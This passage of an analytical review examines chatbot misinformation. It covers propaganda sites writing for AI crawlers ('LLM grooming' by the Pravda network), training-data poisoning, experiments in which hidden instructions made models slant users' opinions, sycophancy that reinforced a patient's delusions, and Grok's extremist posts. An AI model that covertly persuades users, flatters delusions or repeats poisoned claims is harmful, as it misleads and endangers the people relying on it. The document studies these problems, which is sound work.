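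NPR's 6.7% is far below the 28% that NewsGuard found in its January test, although NewsGuard researchers wrote both sets of questions. NPR asked the chatbots questions but did not ask them to write propaganda. The claims and chatbot versions also differed between the two tests, so the gap does not measure the effect of the prompts alone.

Good answers to these questions may depend on someone having already checked the claim. Abu-Fadel also describes a study by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no such fact-checker had. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims, which newspapers also cover, and this coverage may explain some of the difference.

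### The sites behind the answers

Another way to judge chatbots is by the sources they use. Zhou and colleagues studied estimated traffic to 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025. They compared visitors from ordinary search results with visitors from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Media Bias/Fact Check rated each site's accuracy and political lean, as it did for the studies of crawler refusals.

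In 2025, sites rated high or very high for accuracy received 55.3% of visits from ordinary search and a larger share of visits from AI platforms, ranging from 61.5% for Grok to 70.9% for Claude. Academic journals received 10–16% of AI traffic and 1.7% of search traffic. Newspapers received a smaller share of AI traffic than of search traffic, perhaps because many block AI crawlers.

The AI traffic was also more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the sites' shares of traffic, multiplied by 10,000. Ordinary search scored 57, the score for an equal split among about 175 sites. Grok scored 166, equivalent to about 60 sites, and Perplexity scored 475, equivalent to about 21. An error at one large outlet could therefore reach many chatbot users, though the typical outlet is more reliable.

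Differences in political slant were small. On a scale from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), the average was −0.43 for ordinary search, −0.41 for Perplexity and −0.72 for Claude. Claude was less than a third of a point to the left of the other two, although Zhou and colleagues call it "markedly" more left-leaning.

Unlike tests, which cover only the questions that testers ask, traffic data reflect what people really do. But they record only clicks on links, so they miss anyone who reads a false answer and closes the window. Citing a credible source also does not guarantee an accurate answer. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources. Two months earlier, Perplexity had repeated almost half the false claims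 in NewsGuard's test. The two teams used different claims, but Abu-Fadel also cites more direct evidence from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the pages cited in Google's AI summaries did not support about 11% of the summaries' factual claims.

Chatbots cite unreliable sites much more often when asked about topics those sites have covered. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts described a test of this in *Politico*, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length. They picked 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right, and asked seven chatbots about American midterm election candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source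 was partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

The questions followed the sites' own coverage, so the result does not mean that half of all answers to voters rely on such sites. The analysts also counted citations, not false statements, and a partisan site can be accurate. Chatbots cited the left-leaning sites three times as often as the right-leaning ones, which the analysts think may simply be because the left-leaning sites post more often. This skew could therefore come from the amount of text available to search, without any political preference in the model.

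### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is at the centre of the dispute over whether propagandists have reached chatbots through their training data. According to the German broadcaster DW, the network is a group of almost 200 websites that republishes pro-Russian material. It is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of the same name. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims and "infecting the AI models". Researchers call writing for crawlers rather than human readers "LLM grooming".

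The network is large enough to make the concern reasonable. If each of its 3.6 million articles carried one of the 207 claims, each claim would appear in about 17,000 articles on average. That is more than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues usually needed in their short, concentrated training. But a developer would mix the articles with billions of other pages, and the removal of duplicates would delete many of the network's articles. Even if all of them remained, they would make up only about 0.04% of a collection the size of Olmo 3's deduplicated web pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers exclude the network's sites from its training data.

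In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of the network's claims, which DW summarises. Chatbots confirmed the false claims in a third of cases, corrected them in less than half and gave no answer in the rest. Two months later, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24%, counting non-responses as failures. The March rate, measured the same way, was more than half. The drop might come from different claims, updated models or new filters on search. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also cautions that "groomed" behaviour may not last as models change.

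In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result. They asked chatbots about Kremlin-linked claims, with questions ranging from general to narrow. In their Al Jazeera article, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, the researchers say that only 5% of the answers contained false claims. Another 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. Nearly all of these references came in reply to narrow questions about details that closely matched a Pravda story and that the mainstream press had not covered.

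The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable material available. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, its influence would also appear in answers to general questions. Their findings are good evidence against the idea that Pravda has corrupted chatbots in general, and the contrast with NewsGuard's 33% again shows how much the results depend on the questions asked.

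It is weaker evidence against an effect on training, for two reasons. First, counting citations mainly measures retrieval. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has normally just fetched it, whereas a model that learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Second, data voids can also exist in a training corpus. A false claim with few true statements competing against it should be easier for a model to learn, as well as easier for a search to find, so both explanations predict errors on obscure subjects.

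Data voids do not rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can look for subjects that nobody else covers and deliberately publish on them. Commentators at the Russia-focused site Riddle and the legal publication Lawfare describe the problem in roughly this way. On this account, the findings of NewsGuard and of Alyukov and colleagues are compatible, because the network has little influence on most answers but can reach people who ask about its own stories.

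### Answers with the search switched off

The most direct way to separate memory from retrieval is to ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. If a false answer appears only with search on, it depends on the pages the model fetched, but if it also appears with search off, it may come from training. None of the tests above made this comparison. In an appendix to the Pravda study, Alyukov and colleagues explain that they left the search setting on automatic because most people use chatbots that way. Li and colleagues came closer in their experiment with state media, where they controlled which articles the models received.

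Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 30 of 200 questions about well-established false claims when search is on, and to 12 when search is off. Eight questions get false answers both times. The other 22 errors made with search on depended on search, while search corrected four errors. At most eight of the 30 errors that users would see could therefore come from the model's memory.

Even those eight might have another cause, because a model may accept whatever the question assumes. Researchers could check for this by adding false claims that they had invented and that appeared on no web page. If the model without search accepted 3% of the invented claims, researchers should expect about six of its 12 false answers even if the corpus contained no misinformation on the subject. They also need to ask each question several times. In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024)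 found that chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine varied enough that whether a user saw a falsehood was partly a matter of chance.

A public dataset of 33,000 English and Italian texts from seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku, could provide a starting point. De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2026) collected the texts in *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models*. Each model wrote 1,000 texts on each of three subjects (climate change, global warming and health misinformation) in every language the team tested it in. The team asked the models for their views at length and did not ask them to look anything up.

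De Duro and colleagues mapped which words appeared together and which emotions they suggested. All the models had a strong positive tone, which the researchers think could play down serious problems. They did not check the texts for factual errors, so their dataset, SociaLLMisinformation, does not show how often the models produced misinformation. Fact-checkers could estimate this from a random sample of the texts, though several of the models are now old.

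### How much of the error comes from training data

Training data can directly cause almost none of the errors about claims that are only days or weeks old. Such claims make up most of what NewsGuard tests in its regular rounds, and probably much of NPR's test. The corpus might still contribute indirectly, for example if it gives a model too little background information to reject a false report. In the broadcasters' study, sourcing faults were the largest group of problems, and the outdated answers reflect the age of a corpus rather than falsehoods in it.

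The Pravda claims are often old enough for a model to have learned them in training. Alyukov and colleagues found that 5% of the answers in their sample were false, but this includes errors that came from search. Without a test with search switched off, the share that came from training could be anywhere from zero to roughly 5%.

NewsGuard's 35% and the broadcasters' 45% therefore do not measure how often misinformation passes from training data into answers. The best evidence that this happens still comes from the experiments that changed the training text. Wack and colleagues' exploratory analysis of released models also suggests that corrections can influence later answers once they enter the training data. Long-standing myths, such as the advice to cough during a heart attack, would be a better test of what a model learned in training than recent news, because both the myths and their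 corrections have been in circulation for years.

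## Experiments on what slanted or false answers do to readers

A false or slanted answer matters mainly if someone believes it, repeats it or acts on it. In 2023, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in the journal *Science* that people would find errors from chatbots unusually hard to unlearn. They ran no experiment of their own, and built the argument from older research on how people learn:

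- People ask a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to a new belief.
- They learn more readily from a source that seems confident and knowledgeable. People signal doubt with pauses, corrections and phrases such as "I think", as Birhane explains in Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes in their users* (2023), while a chatbot writes fluently whether or not it is right.
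- Once they have an answer, their curiosity fades and they give later evidence less weight.
- Repetition strengthens a belief, even a false one, and companies are building chatbots into search engines and phones, so people will meet the same errors more often.

If this is right, correcting a model does not correct the people who have already learned from it, and they may pass the error on. Kidd and Birhane thought children were most at risk.

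Experiments have since tested whether slanted output changes opinions, whether knowing that it comes from AI matters, and whether errors continue after people stop using the AI. The claim about later evidence is the least tested, because none of the experiments described here gave people a false answer from a chatbot and then measured how well a correction worked.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

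For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed, and a hidden instruction made the model argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction.

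The assistants also changed what people said they believed. In a survey straight after the task, 45% of writers with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effect was small for both the favourable assistant (d = 0.22) and the critical one (d = 0.19).

People took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote more in line with their assistant's view, so laziness does not explain the change in the writing. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

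*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman with 2,582 participants, found the same kind of shift on more contested subjects. These included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' opinions moved about half a point towards the assistant's on a scale from 1 to 5.

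Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. This fits an old idea in psychology that people may come to hold a view after putting it into their own words.

### Talking to a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each person played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They chose an initial split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

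Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large changes for conversations that averaged about five messages, though the money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by moving it.

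In the other task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. The slanted chatbots changed opinions significantly more than the neutral one in five of eight comparisons. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised its slant. They seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

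Fisher and colleagues write that people moved even further when the chatbot shared their politics, which would drive the two camps apart. But in their budget results, the largest changes came when the chatbot opposed the person's politics. A single slanted model that everyone used would therefore move both camps in the same direction. Readers would be more likely to polarise if each camp had its own chatbot, or if one chatbot answered each camp in that camp's own terms, as a model trained on two hostile camps can do.

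A model can also be set up to calm an argument. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings to people during a political disagreement. They could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. The conversations improved, and people became more committed to treating opponents fairly in a democracy.

### Errors that continue after the AI has gone

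Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Volunteers sorted pictures of invented tissue samples into healthy and diseased by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. Some saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, with each picture. The researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance, making them right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

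In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI got 35% of the affected samples wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. When the researchers took the AI away, the first group still got 18% wrong and the second got 5% wrong, so nearly half of the extra errors remained. In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. People in that experiment who practised alone first got 7% wrong, then 37% wrong with the AI, so practising did not protect them.

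People probably went on making errors partly because they had learned something from the AI's labels, not only because they were slow to start paying attention again. Vicente and Matute also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI put 58% of these in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. Inattention alone would not push people towards that category. But the second test came immediately after the first, and the volunteers were students and online participants with no medical training.

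The same researchers tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). A general reminder that AI can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved the errors that people made once they no longer had the AI's help, from about 28% of the affected samples to 14%. In a third experiment, people who had been warned and had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone. Warnings may have helped more here than in the writing experiments because people could see that a label was wrong by looking carefully at the sample, whereas they couldn't check an opinion about the death penalty in this way.

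### Bias that grows with repeated exchange

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tracked how a small bias passed from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty volunteers looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy overall. Half the groups were more sad, but the volunteers answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

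A new group of 50 people then did the task, seeing the program's answer only after giving each of their own. Their share of "more sad" judgements rose from about 50% to 61% in the final round. The share did not rise among people who saw other people's answers instead.

Part of the difference came from the program's stronger bias and part from the label "AI". The share reached only 55% among people who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person, which directly supports the claim that trust in the source matters.

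The program exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3% bias when trained on accurate labels, but when the labels were random with the same bias, it called every group sad, much as a model that always picks the most likely word calls every doctor "he". Glickman and Sharot describe the result as a snowball effect, but they did not train a second program on the answers of people who had seen the first, so continued growth in the bias is a prediction.

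The loop can also make people more accurate. In another task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. They thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

### When chatbots leave people better informed

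The best evidence against a general decline in knowledge comes from Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the subjects with a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again.

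Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell. The changes were almost the same size in the chatbot and search groups. On the scale of the study's statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02 to that (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The data are therefore consistent with people learning anywhere from about a third less to about half more from a chatbot than from search. Chatbot users also finished 6–10% sooner. Agreement with progressive views rose equally in both groups during the research, so a shift to the left after using a chatbot need not come from the chatbot's slant.

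The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents this as evidence that chatbots leave people better informed. That conclusion is fair for ordinary questions on well-covered subjects, where the answers were presumably mostly right. The evidence does not show what happens when an answer is wrong, or when someone asks about a subject that only a propaganda site has covered.

Luettgau and colleagues also ran a trial with 1,711 people in which they told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed the average gain in knowledge. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it would have pushed some people towards a false statement and others away from it. These effects could cancel out in the average, so the trial is weaker evidence that persuasion has no effect than it first appears.

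American results agree with the main finding. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet access and about as much as people who used Google. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that people's engagement and political confidence mattered more to their learning than the chatbot's explanations did.

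Chatbots can even weaken false beliefs that people already hold firmly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which they had instructed to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

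This is a problem for the strongest form of Kidd and Birhane's argument, because these people had made up their minds long before and still gave weight to new evidence. It also shows that a short conversation with a chatbot can have a lasting effect. False arguments might have lasting effects too, although the effects of true ones may well last longer, since people keep meeting facts that support them.

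### Medical decisions

People can make poor decisions even with help from a model that performs well on its own. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, three models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion, so much of the error came from the interaction between the person and the model.

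Readers can also find a careful answer less credible because of its style. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts of two medical chatbots. They took short, directive language as a sign of competence and found a chatbot less credible when it offered options or invited the patient to decide. Several felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value. By that standard, a firm but wrong instruction to cough during a heart attack could seem more competent than a correct reply that hedges. However, the participants were judging other people's conversations and had no symptoms of their own.

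Patients do act on what chatbots tell them. *More than Decision Support* (2026), which traced patients' use of chatbots over time, describes a woman who consulted two models about a problem with her ear. Both called it serious and recommended an examination, and she promptly went to a doctor. This was a sensible response to cautious advice, but interviews like these cannot show how often people follow bad advice.

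### Slants that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments used a strong slant that the researchers chose. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the model's complete suggestions supported the intended side and another 8% were balanced, which leaves at most 6% for the other side, a lean of about 80 percentage points. A model that argued for one side 60% of the time and the other 40% would have a lean of 20 points. If the effect shrank in proportion, the 10-point rise in the share of people who called social media good would become 2.5 points. This is only a rough guide, because a mild slant might be harder to notice, or too weak to have any effect.

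A few experiments used unmodified models. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, report that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. They consider this effect at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) describes models that moved American voters towards Joe Biden without any instruction to persuade. For comparison, heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports shifts of up to 10 points in large experiments before elections in several countries.

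Unplanned slants can affect more than votes. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. People who viewed these pictures, for a second and a half at a time, picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of choices beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found that suggestions from a model they call Western-centric led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. Their experiment had 118 participants and measured writing, not beliefs.

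Even these results do not isolate the effect of the training corpus, because a released model's slant may come from post-training. They also do not isolate the effect of the slanted sentences. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being given a certain chatbot, but the user helps decide what the conversation contains. A therapist and an internet troll assigned the same rude chatbot will have very different conversations with it. Likewise, a chatbot's slant on immigration has no effect on someone who only asks it about tax forms.

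### From one conversation to an electorate

A small average effect can still involve many people. Take a country with 50 million eligible voters, about the size of Britain's electorate. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from a survey that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. Suppose that all of them discuss one policy issue with a model that leans the same way, and that Aldahoul and Ibrahim's 3.5 points means that 3.5 in every 100 change sides:

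50,000,000 × 0.13 × 0.035 = 227,500 people

That is just under half a percent of the electorate. If opinion had been evenly split and everyone voted on that issue, the margin would change by 0.9 percentage points, enough to decide a very close referendum. The answer falls quickly under less generous assumptions:

| Share of these users who discuss the issue | Share of the effect that lasts until the vote | People who change sides | Share of the electorate |
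|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 227,500 | 0.46% |
| A quarter | All | about 57,000 | 0.11% |
| A quarter | A third | about 19,000 | 0.04% |

The quarter and the third are illustrative figures, because nobody has measured either. The first row may be too high. In the same British survey, only 9% of people named chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages were requests for practical help with looking up information, writing and processing documents. Many of those conversations may not involve a disputed policy. The 3.5 points is also an average change in position, and people can become slightly less opposed to a policy without changing sides.

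The estimate could be higher under other assumptions. More people probably use chatbots for politics now than in 2024, and repeated conversations might add to the effect, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's task with faces. But if popular models leaned in different directions, many of the changes would cancel out in the national total, even though just as many people had changed their minds.

The estimate also does not account for what these people would have read instead. If a search engine would have moved them three points in the same direction, the chatbot would add only half a point, and the 227,500 in the first row would fall to 32,500.

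## Reported incidents and what caused them

When a chatbot shifts opinion by a few points, nobody can pick out the voters it persuaded. Incident reports, by contrast, start with a known error or injury, and investigators then look for the cause. They have to consider the training data, post-training, retrieval, the user's question, and the operator, which is the company that runs the chatbot. Operators put standing instructions in the model's input, and these can change its answers without further training.

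### A patient who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a clinical report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide bought online in place of salt. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

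The doctors never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read that bromide can take the place of chloride, and they think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. They worked out from the dates that he had used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer also included bromide. It had a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

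Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so a model could learn the answer from accurate chemistry texts. This evidence therefore does not point to a false claim in the training data. The failure more likely happened because the question left out the word "food" and because post-training had not taught the model to ask what the substitute was for. The missing word is a guess, since the man's wording is lost.

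Later accounts made the case sound more certain. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the chatbot suggested replacing chloride with bromide, and that the doctors, in their own test, asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The clinical report describes the doctors' question as more general, and bromide is a much less alarming answer to that question.

The blood test proves that the man was poisoned, and his account plausibly links the injury to the chatbot. But the case doesn't show how often such advice does harm, because it could have occurred whether a hundred people or a million had asked ChatGPT about chloride.

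A record of the conversation makes a case report much stronger. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes extracts from a patient's chats. The chatbot appeared to support the man's delusions and contradict medical advice, which looks like the sycophancy that researchers find in tests. Substance use caused the psychosis, though the chatbot may have prolonged or worsened it. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT and got treatment late. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often warns of a stroke. A wrong diagnosis could come from almost any of the possible causes, including a poor description of the symptoms.

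### Jokes and liver tests in Google's summaries

In May 2024, shortly after Google introduced AI Overviews to all its American users, one of these search summaries used a satirical article to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Another recommended glue for getting cheese to stick to pizza. Google explained both answers in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and few serious pages discussed it, but a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website. The search system found that page, and the summary linked to it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

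Both errors therefore came from retrieval, although the model also contributed by treating jokes as advice. Google responded by limiting satire and forum posts as sources and blocking summaries for nonsensical questions.

Some of the reported answers came from faked screenshots. Google said that people had shared a very large number of these, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. It also said it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it is not the rate of false answers.

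Google had said that it tightened the rules on when AI Overviews appear for health questions, but in January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the summaries were still giving misleading medical advice. According to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), the errors included dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google removed the summaries for some questions about normal liver test ranges, but slightly reworded questions could still produce them. Google would not discuss individual removals, and said it acts when summaries lack context.

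To find out what went wrong in a summary that has been removed, an investigator would have to compare it with the pages it linked to. If a page gave separate ranges for men and women and the summary merged them, the model made the error when summarising. If the page gave only one range, the error came from the source or from the search system that chose it.

### Grok's praise for Hitler

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The weekend before, xAI had added an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Two days after the posts, Czopek (2025) wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that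 Grok's training, its instructions and the material it aggregates had probably all played a role.

xAI then published a different explanation. It blamed an update containing old code, which had made Grok susceptible to the posts that X users were writing, including extremist ones. The company said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. Musk had given another reason, that Grok was too eager to please its users. xAI removed the code and said it had redesigned the system. By then Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content for insulting its president, according to Maginative.

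If the model was the same before, during and after those 16 hours, its training data cannot explain why the extremist output began and ended when it did. The training data may still have made that output possible, because Grok presumably learned extremist rhetoric from it. But only xAI investigated, and it has an interest in blaming a brief coding error because it wants customers to trust its model. Its explanation also does not establish how much the new instruction contributed.

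On 13 July, Musk turned to training data, posting that the internet holds a vast amount of left-wing text, much less right-wing text and little in between. A surplus of left-wing text is an unlikely explanation for a chatbot praising Hitler. Ceron and colleagues also counted more left-wing than right-wing text, but most of the text they sampled was politically neutral, which contradicts Musk's claim that there is little in between.

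### False information for voters

A year earlier, on 21 July 2024, Grok gave users the false information that ballot deadlines had passed in Washington and eight other states. President Joe Biden had just ended his re-election campaign, so the answer implied that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot there. Cornfield (2024), in *A chatbot spread falsehood about WA elections*, reports that people shared the answer repeatedly until X corrected it on 31 July. Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in their states, wrote to Musk to demand changes. Fortune (2024) reports that by late August, Grok was sending people who asked about the election to the government's voting site.

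The officials could show that Grok's answer was wrong and how long it stayed uncorrected, but not where it came from. News of Biden's withdrawal was too recent to be in the training corpus. The deadlines were much older, so Grok could have learned a wrong date in training, taken one from posts on X or invented one. The correction doesn't show which of these happened, since a link to an official site helps voters whatever the cause.

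In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, written for *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked popular chatbots for guides to the midterm elections at addresses in every American county. When a guide named a congressional district, it was the wrong one 22% of the time. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong district and cited a small voter-guide site that contained the same error. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it, and corrected the page.

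That site labels much of its content as AI-generated. One model's mistake may therefore have reached another model's answer through web search, without anyone training the second model on it. OpenAI already had a partnership to supply ChatGPT with trusted election information, but this did not prevent the error.

Other mistakes in the test are harder to trace. Google's AI Mode described Steny Hoyer, a Maryland congressman, as facing a challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January. That answer could have come from outdated training data or an outdated web page. Amazon said it had identified the cause of Alexa's errors, and it stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Reporters asked the questions, so the test shows what voters could have read, but not whether any of them prepared for the wrong race.

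### A nonsense phrase traced to training text

The best-supported case of an error coming from a training corpus involved no injury. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that sounds technical. It seems to have arisen when two biology papers from the 1950s were digitised and the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The term then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

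The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. A version of GPT-3.5 assigned the phrase 2.2 times the probability of the best alternative, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

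The models fetched nothing from the web in such a test, and an attempt to please the user would not explain their output, so memorised training text is by far the best explanation. But the snippets strongly prompted the phrase, so the test does not show how often a model would use it unprompted. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, and some authors may have copied it from each other or mistranslated it themselves. One publisher issued a correction, and another issued a contested retraction.

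The evidence for each cause varies widely:

| Incident | Most likely source of the fault | Basis for that view | Role of the training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Unclear question, answer without a warning | Patient's account, doctors' retest | Probably supplied a true statement |
| Rocks and glue | Retrieval of jokes | Google's account | None needed |
| Liver-test summaries | Retrieval or summarising | How the product works | Unknown |
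| Grok's extremist posts | Operator's code and instructions, users' posts | xAI's account, timing | Background at most |
| Ballot deadlines | Not established | – | Unknown |
| Burke County district | Retrieval of a page with an error | Cited page, owner's correction | None needed |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Training corpus | Comparison of several models | Main cause |

Only the case in the last row seems to come mainly from training data. The table can't show whether training data causes one in seven harmful answers overall, because the cases were hand-picked and retrieval errors are easier to trace. Retrieval errors often leave a link, which training errors do not.

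### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect incidents so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database is a public archive built from submitted reports and its editor's research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

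The two methods give very different totals. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026, more than 14 times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Neither total measures how dangerous AI is. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database could come from more harm, more users, more journalists covering AI or more work by the people who maintain the list.

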